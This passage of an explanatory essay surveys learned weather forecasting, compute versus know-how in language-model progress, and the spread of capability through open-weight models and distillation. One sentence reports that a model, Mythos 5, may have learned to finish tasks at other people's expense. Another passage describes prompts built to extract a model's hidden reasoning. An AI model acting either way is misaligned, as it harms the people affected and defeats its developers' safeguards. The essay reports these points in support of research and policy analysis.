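Some researchers are putting theory back into learned forecasting models. Xinhua's *AI-powered system increases accuracy in predicting typhoon tracks* (2026) describes a Chinese team that added methods from the theory of error growth to a learned model called FuXi. The methods identify the small changes in the starting state that are most likely to alter a typhoon's path, and the team builds its ensemble of forecasts from those changes. In tests on 62 typhoons, the system was about as accurate as the leading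 systems one day ahead and more accurate at up to five days. It needed 31 forecasts, compared with 51 for the leading systems.

### Extremes and hurricanes

A network that learns from past weather might fail on weather more extreme than any it has seen. Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 with tropical cyclones stronger than any in the training data, and the learned model could not forecast them. But networks can apply what they learned from similar weather in another region, which helps with events that are unprecedented only locally, such as Dubai's extreme rainfall in 2024. In August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, three of whom worked on the cyclone study, still listed unprecedented extremes among the failures of learned models.

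Local records are easier to study because they are more common. Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined record-breaking temperatures and winds around the world and found that learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, especially for heat. ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast did better.

Wessel and colleagues think this comparison was unfair. The learned models gave single forecasts and were trained to minimise squared error, which makes a network predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C and the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, so the model won't predict a record, even though it may have the information to put the chance of one at 50%. A single run of a physical model instead gives one possible outcome, such as 42°C.

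They compared ensembles instead, and counted a temperature as a record if it was above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. In this table, the second and fourth columns cover forecasts three days ahead, and the third covers forecasts up to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Improvement in predicting whether a record would fall | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed ÷ records forecast |
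|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF physical, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The physical ensemble predicted far too few records. The statistical correction fixed most of the outright misses but made the ensemble predict too many. The learned models predicted nearly the right number. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the older single forecasts. It measures how accurate each model could be after an ideal statistical correction. By that measure, GraphCast beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast for every variable, type of record and time range considered.

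For heat records, the newer models seem to have closed the gap, which may have been smaller than it looked. But Wessel and colleagues covered only one year and heat over land. Local records are also an easier test than Sun's cyclones, because a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the network was trained on plenty of weather from Madrid.

By early September 2026, DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks up to 30% more accurately than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, according to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. In October, it predicted three days ahead, to within a few hours, when Hurricane Isaias would reach land. The European and American physical ensembles predicted landfall at least a day too late and too far west, as Lowry reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All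 AI Models are Created Equal*. In predicting storm strength, DeepMind's model did only about as well as the official forecasts over the season.

ECMWF's learned model predicted storm strength so badly in 2025 that assuming the historical average would have been more accurate. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction applies only to the single forecast, so Lowry warned readers not to trust the learned ensemble's estimates of strength this season.

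The results for storm strength fit poorly with the idea that builders who know more theory make safer systems. Lowry, a meteorologist, told NPR that most of the people who develop AI forecasting models are software engineers, not meteorologists (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Yet DeepMind's model was among the best on storm strength, while the model from ECMWF, a leading centre of meteorology, was among the worst. But ECMWF understood the problem well enough to correct it.

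### Checking forecasts every day

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. National centres score their models by common rules and share the results, which let Keisler compare a one-person project with ECMWF. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes the archive of ensemble forecasts that the centres have shared for 20 years. Forecasts can be scored and shared without knowing why a model works. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told NPR that not knowing makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". But the National Hurricane Center could see how DeepMind's model performed, and began using it in official forecasts in 2025.

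The Center's forecasters compare several physical and learned models, then decide what to tell the public. They change the official forecast gradually, because a storm's predicted path can move a long way from one model run to the next, and a city can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. For Isaias, their blended forecast of the storm's strength was better than DeepMind's.

The system was tested in 2026, when ECMWF was preparing a major upgrade of its physical model. The upgrade improved the physical forecasts but changed the analyses that learned models start from. Before introducing it, ECMWF ran the learned models on two months of the new analyses. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well as before, but GraphCast, Aurora and ECMWF's own AIFS did worse. AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% in some cases, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues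 in *Implementation of AIFS v2*.

The three models that got worse had all been trained further on recent ECMWF analyses, which had made them more accurate but also more sensitive to changes in those analyses. GraphCast's forecasts became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the new system treats sea ice differently. ECMWF fine-tuned the next version of AIFS on samples of the new analyses and released it with the upgrade. That removed the problem except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic, where there had been little winter data to train on.

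ECMWF could prevent this failure without knowing what AIFS computes internally, but it had to suspect that new starting states might cause errors in a learned model's forecasts. It also needed time, computers and staff to check before the public relied on the result. A company that sold forecasts from one learned model, with no physical model for comparison, might not have found the problem until its customers reported it.

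Meteorological knowledge also helps people find faults that don't show up in forecast scores. The first AIFS misrepresented the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. The second version gets it about right, but this didn't directly improve the scores. Only people who knew how the air should move would have thought to check for the error. In weather forecasting, safety practice therefore depends more on the institution that uses the network than on whoever trained it, but that institution has to understand the atmosphere.

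Daily scoring works less well when outcomes are rare or take a long time to arrive. Three-day forecasts can be tested every day, but a year contains fewer than nine separate six-week periods for testing six-week forecasts. Very strong storms are so uncommon that a model could do well for several seasons before one occurs that it can't forecast well. Climate projections are even harder to test, since they concern conditions outside recent experience and nobody can check them for decades.

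Scoring also can't prevent deliberate attacks. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* cites a study in which changes equivalent to tampering with one weather satellite misdirected a learned model's forecasts. ECMWF screens incoming observations for anomalies, according to Snell's *Behind every forecast* (2026), but an attacker would try to disguise the changes as ordinary measurement errors.

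These protections also don't extend to people who download the model. GraphCast's weights are public, and anyone can still run it on ECMWF's open data. Since the upgrade in May 2026, those forecasts have started from analyses that make GraphCast less accurate, and users can't easily tell unless they score their forecasts or follow ECMWF's announcements.

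## Language models: how much progress comes from compute and how much from know-how

To improve a language model, a developer needs more compute or better training methods, and finding better methods takes engineering know-how. If most progress has come from compute, a rich newcomer could reach the frontier with little know-how, and anyone without money will stay behind. Money alone won't be enough if most progress has come from know-how. Researchers' estimates of the two contributions conflict.

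### A regression on 809 models

The broadest attempt is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens and colleagues took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute as six operations for every weight and every token of training text. Then they fitted this equation:

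ln[score / (1 − score)] = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which suits a score that can't exceed 100%. With ten times the compute, a model that would have scored 50% scores about 69%, and one that would have scored 90% scores about 95%. The period effect is the gain developers in general made over time without using more compute. The developer effect is one company's usual advantage over small developers, and the remainder is what is specific to the individual model.

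Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute multiplier = 10^(effect / 0.79)

The period effect between the first year of the data and the last nine months was 0.69, which means that a developer in the later period needed about 7.5 times less compute for the same score. Companies differed even more. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and Nvidia got 61 times as much.

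This gives a substitution curve for real models. Only the product of compute and the multipliers affects the predicted score, just as only the product of researcher-years and compute mattered in the earlier invented example. A small developer could match Nvidia's score by using 61 times the compute. All ten large developers in the analysis were estimated to be more efficient than the small ones, so newcomers generally needed more compute than established companies to reach the same level. Know-how explains only part of this difference, because the developer effect also includes better data and the use of stronger models as teachers.

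Compute mattered most at the frontier. The best model in the first period of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute. In the regression, compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 between the two models. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' own advantages 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3.

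The compute needed to reach a given level of performance below the frontier fell sharply. Google's Flan-UL2 took about 10²³ operations to train and scored just over 15%. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with a fiftieth of the compute. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold, but they mention that figure only in passing and don't give details.

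### Problems with the regression

The estimate for the frontier compares only two models, Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, and neither is a good choice. Llama 2 was not really at the frontier, because GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and was far more capable. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations is an outside estimate.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If better methods multiply the value of compute, then

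share of progress from compute = ln(growth in compute) / [ln(growth in compute) + ln(growth in efficiency)]

With 5,000-fold growth in compute and 7.5-fold growth in efficiency, compute's share is 81%. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the starting point is GPT-4 instead of Llama 2, compute grew about 200-fold and its share is 72%. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is also ten times too high, the share falls to 60%. Compute still accounts for most of the progress, but not nearly all of it. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from this source, and compute remained the main factor, but this also removed important closed models from a study of the frontier.

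The value of compute also seems to depend on a model's size. For the large developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 among their smaller models but by only 0.47 among their larger ones. At the lower rate, the 5,000-fold increase in compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5-point gain, and the multiplier for shared progress would be about 50 instead of 7.5. This estimate gives know-how a much larger role. It comes from the same data but is based on only 61 models, so it is hardly conclusive.

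The data give only very imprecise estimates of know-how at the leading companies. OpenAI's estimated multiplier is about 10, but a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 550, and the results for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise. The equation also leaves 47% of the variation in scores unexplained. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Some of that gap may come from know-how, and some from luck, specialisation or errors in the compute estimates.

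The sample leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them because they couldn't measure the compute these models use while answering. The exclusion was reasonable, but it left out the biggest recent improvement in methods. With reasoning models included, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

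The figures for low-compute models have the opposite problem and probably exaggerate what a small developer can do. The smallest model to pass a low bar is by definition an extreme case, and among hundreds of models, some will pass through luck or because their training suited the test. Nvidia also made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and training what was left on the larger model's outputs, a form of distillation. The compute total of 2.5 × 10²¹ operations seems to cover only that last step, because it is only enough to train a model of this size on about 100 billion tokens. A developer without the larger model would have needed much more compute.

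### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods had made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, a procedure called ablation, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

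Most improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. But a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, because the improvements partly overlap. Generous allowances for better data and other methods that the researchers didn't test bring the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

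Most of the missing progress appears only in larger training runs. Suppose the loss above its unavoidable minimum falls in proportion to C^(−a) for an LSTM and C^(−b) for a transformer, where C is training compute and *b* is larger than *a*. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor of

gain = constant × C^(b/a − 1)

The transformer's advantage grows as training runs get larger. In the experiments it was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower level, and the researchers estimated it at about 77 for the amount of compute in use in 2017. These measurements imply that the advantage grows roughly 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

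Another method that depends on scale is the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 a team that included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who later co-founded Anthropic, advised developers to increase the text more slowly than the model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little compute in a small run but a good deal in a large one.

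Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical size for notable models in 2023. At that size, the switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better division of compute 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,400-fold. The first two, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of about 20, less than the 32-fold improvement that they attribute to hardware in a decade.

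If this is right, small developers gained much less from published methods than large developers did. They would also have had trouble discovering those methods, which can look useless in a small test. This kind of know-how comes from large experiments, which only a few companies can afford.

The extrapolation is long, though. The largest test models had 29 million weights, and the 2023 runs used roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the tests, so a small error in either exponent would change the result a lot. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* nevertheless accepts the experiments as good evidence that such methods are very important. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in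 an online debate about algorithmic progress, objects that the ablations covered only six techniques. It lists many others from the published designs of DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese model families, including ways to compress a model's working memory and to predict several tokens at once. The experiments also include methods only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important.

The 50-fold and 8,000-fold savings at the low end of the regression came partly from better data and stronger teacher models. The ablations tested neither, so their results don't necessarily contradict those savings, though they seem to. Small developers may have gained a lot from text and models that others had already produced, and little from new network designs. Using others' text and models helps them catch up with an existing model, but is much less useful for building one that is better than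 any that exists.

### Why the yearly rates differ

Estimates of how fast efficiency rises depend on what researchers hold constant. The rates are fairly low when they hold loss constant. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 2.8-fold a year, of which Gundlach and colleagues can account for 2.1-fold. Cunningham and colleagues note that reaching the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, had become 700 times as efficient by 2026, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

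Benchmark scores give higher rates, partly because post-training can improve them without lowering the pretraining loss. The 7.5-fold shared gain on MMLU-Pro took about 1.6 years, which is roughly 3.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks, included reasoning models and got about sixfold. They modelled capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained each generation in much the same way. The average was 0.168. Across leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

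The overall estimate is so uncertain because the three Llama generations gave very different results when used separately. Llama 1 implied a fivefold gain a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to discard it. Their equation also assumes that every developer gets the same percentage gain, whatever the size of its training run. The LSTM experiments cast doubt on that assumption, but Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test it.

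The rates inside companies may be higher still. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year and guesses how a company might arrive at that figure. Suppose it trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the company reports a gain of about 3.3. But if the new methods with 10²⁵ operations would only match the old methods with 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain at the old size is 2.5. Both calculations are legitimate, but the second is the better guide for a developer that can't afford the larger run.

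### Anthropic's account

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that the growth in capabilities in recent years had come mostly from algorithmic progress rather than compute, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Most of that year's Claude models stayed under 10²⁶ operations, a limit that includes post-training, according to backslashN. The outside estimate for GPT-4.5, a much weaker model from early 2025, is about 40 times that limit.

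The different periods explain some of the conflict, since the regression stops in March 2025. But the choice of models matters at least as much, because a cheaper model had already overtaken a more expensive one by then. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the same month as GPT-4.5. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI writer Ethan Mollick said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that it scored 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues also put it ahead, by 2.22 to 2.09 on their scale, when it was allowed to reason at length.

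Estimates of progress also depend on whether they use pretraining loss or benchmarks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 even though its pretraining loss was worse than GPT-4.5's. Radar Digital also reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a similar acceleration in measured capabilities. Researchers disagree about the reason for this difference.

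Reasoning models make it harder to separate the contributions of compute and know-how because they move some of the compute from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but made them much more expensive to run. Someone who counts only training operations will credit that whole gain to better methods, even though each answer takes extra computation.

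Both sides may be right about the models they examined. With Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute and a sixfold gain in efficiency, the formula puts compute's share at 47%. If training compute only doubles each year, the share is 28%. Kaplan's point about overestimates could therefore change the answer for the whole industry if outsiders have made the same mistake about other companies. But Anthropic may be unusual. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their data. Its strongest models may also have exceeded the limit. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 may have needed about 3 × 10²⁶.

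Others who follow the companies closely lean towards Kaplan's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. This is more informed opinion than measurement, and Cunningham and colleagues still count how fast efficiency is growing inside the companies among the biggest unknowns.

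### Companies buy know-how with compute

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is cheap for a leading AI company. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed and the September 2026 rental price of $3.28 an hour, the run would cost about $230 million, or about 2% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. Much of that spending goes to serving customers, but laboratories also use a large part of their compute for experiments that never become products.

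Much of the know-how comes from those experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*). Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says such tests are essential before an expensive run. Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

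Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship:

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI agents. If agents quadruple a company's research labour and its research compute stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If compute quadruples too, progress is four times as fast. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have had good reason to expand its research compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. The exponents are one researcher's assumption, but any model in which labour and compute depend on each other implies that extra labour speeds up progress less when compute doesn't grow with it.

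Progress that seems to come from compute can also depend on know-how. Chips get faster with each generation and large runs use more of them, so engineers have to work hard to keep them busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses the same percentage of its chips' peak speed as it did a year ago, but on a much bigger run. An outsider would record growth in compute and no progress in methods, and would miss the engineering that made the run possible. A newcomer with the same chips but less skilled engineers would get fewer useful operations from the chips.

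### What keeps newcomers from the frontier

If progress depends mainly on compute, a newcomer with little know-how could reach the frontier, but only if it were very rich. Spending brought xAI, a young company, close to the leading developers but not ahead of them. According to Transformer, its Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' better methods.

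If progress comes mainly from know-how, developers still need a kind of understanding to reach the frontier, and the worry that cheap compute gives the lead to developers who know less is mostly mistaken. But know-how may be a less durable barrier than money. Employees take it with them when they change jobs, rivals publish it, and AI agents can increasingly supply it. The 7.5-fold shared gain in the regression shows that much of this know-how had already spread by early 2025.

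Developers can also know how to train a capable model without knowing what it will do. Reinforcement learning improved the Sonnet models without changing their pretraining loss much, but it may also have trained Mythos 5 to reason its way towards finishing a task at other people's expense. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning and so create new risks to alignment. Better know-how can therefore make frontier models more capable while developers fall further behind in understanding their failures.

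Acquiring know-how takes expensive experiments, so the largest spenders have an advantage whether progress comes from compute or know-how. A cheap final training run is weak evidence that a small company could have produced the same model, because the cost of that run excludes the failed experiments that came before it.

### How long a $100 million capability stays expensive

If efficiency grows by a factor of *r* each year and nothing else changes, the time for the cost of a fixed capability to fall from $100 million to $1 million is

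years = ln(100) / ln(r)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to fall to $1 million | Years if chips also improve by 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The threefold rate is close to the estimates based on loss, and the sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. The 60-fold rate comes from an 8,000-fold saving, assuming it took the 2.2 years from January 2023 to March 2025. It is probably far too fast for most capabilities, since it is based on a low score on one benchmark and on the most extreme small models. Even a rate measured at the frontier may be too fast for methods that work best at large scale, because frontier runs keep getting larger while the runs needed for a fixed capability don't.

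The $1 million price also applies only to a developer with the newest methods. One that needs 61 times as much compute, like the small developers in the comparison with Nvidia, would pay $61 million. A newcomer with less know-how must therefore wait longer than the table suggests, learn the methods, or start from someone else's model.

Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute become outdated at the same rate. McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead, as IT之家 reports. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months. After that, a developer could build it while staying below the lower threshold too.

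## Open-weight models: how fast capability spreads and what safety work comes with it

A newcomer that can't afford to train a frontier model can often download an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the frontier. In 2026 most of the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies with much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. These companies are a good test of whether capability spreads to developers who understand their systems less, and whether those developers are less careful.

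### How far behind they are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and identified the most recent date on which the best model overall had not been significantly better.

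That figure depends on what counts as catching up. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI resampled its data many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat an older leading model in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is lenient because the older model may have won up to 95% of them. If the open model must have the higher central estimate, the average lag rises to six months.

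Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows how the stricter rule works. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind when it came out.

The average gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public benchmarks, and the leading closed labs don't release all their best models.

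AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking ability. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst with no security training, and the hardest need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April, matched a closed model from the previous November.

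AISI also tested the models on a longer task, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

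More recent figures, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are at the upper end of this range.

| Test | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 |
| AISI's simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
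| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | About 7 |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Neither change is large. The lag hasn't grown steadily the way it did in the worked example of a small developer with a fixed budget, probably because open developers have growing budgets and can learn from the leaders.

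All these figures describe the past. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched the frontier from before those jumps, which doesn't show how long open models will take to match the frontier after them. Anthropic's Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But strong scores on general benchmarks don't prove that Amodei was wrong about hacking.

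A model half a year behind the frontier can still be useful to attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

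### Three ways for capability to spread

Capability spreads most slowly through published methods. A developer reads how another company built its model and trains its own, as the MIT students did with AlphaFold 3. This needs compute, data and people who can turn a paper into working code, and the closed laboratories now publish little of what they know.

Capability spreads much faster when a developer releases a model's weights, because recipients don't have to train anything. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. The largest open models are about a terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary portable drive.

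Distillation is in between. The developer sends questions to a stronger model, the teacher, saves its answers, and trains its own model, the student, to predict them. The student's loss is

loss = −average of log(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token)

This is the usual pretraining loss, except that the teacher model generated the text. The developer needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so anyone with an account can try it.

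A worked solution teaches the student model much more than a bare answer, because it shows every step. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the difference with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. On a test of school maths problems, the model scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. On harder competition problems, it scored 11% after training on final answers and 12% to 16% after training on worked solutions. The school maths result probably overstates the benefit a little, since a model that starts below 1% may partly be learning how to set out an answer. The competition result suggests that a small student can't learn everything its teacher can do.

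Developers can also get a lot of use from a few answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

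### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and Z.ai took billions of tokens. They describe fake accounts, resellers who hide the source of requests, and prompts designed to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. They call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and believe the Chinese government probably knew about it.

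China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a common and neutral technique, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). It accused Washington of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)).

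The two governments agree that Chinese developers distil models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to train competing models. Accounts differ on how much of the Chinese companies' progress it explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

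The amounts of text involved support the second view, at least for pretraining. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so five billion tokens of distilled text would be about 0.03% of the total. A developer therefore still has to pretrain a strong model before distillation helps much. But a small amount of good text can matter a great deal in post-training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second on one general ranking, third on another and first on one for designing web pages. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, attributes the model's performance mainly to Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and architecture, and relatively little to distillation.

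A company that combines distilled data with better methods of its own could build a model that surpasses the ones it distilled, as Kimi K3 apparently did on web design. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", but that would be true only of a company that relied on distillation alone.

To settle this, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the two. Only the companies could do that at full scale, and they have little reason to publish the results.

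### What the new developers know

In the stone-piling example, the leading Chinese developers would be trained engineers rather than farmers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips. Before founding Moonshot, Yang Zhilin was a lead author of two well-known papers on language models. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba is one of the largest technology companies in the world.

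Chinese developers of open-weight models have less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. US export rules also limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. If compute can substitute for understanding, developers with less compute should need more understanding to reach the same level of capability, and these companies' published research suggests that they have it.

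DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the export rules. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip just to manage communication, so that data could travel while the others calculated. They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. With the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, that gives

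training compute ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about a sixth of the outside estimate for GPT-4. V3 also scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

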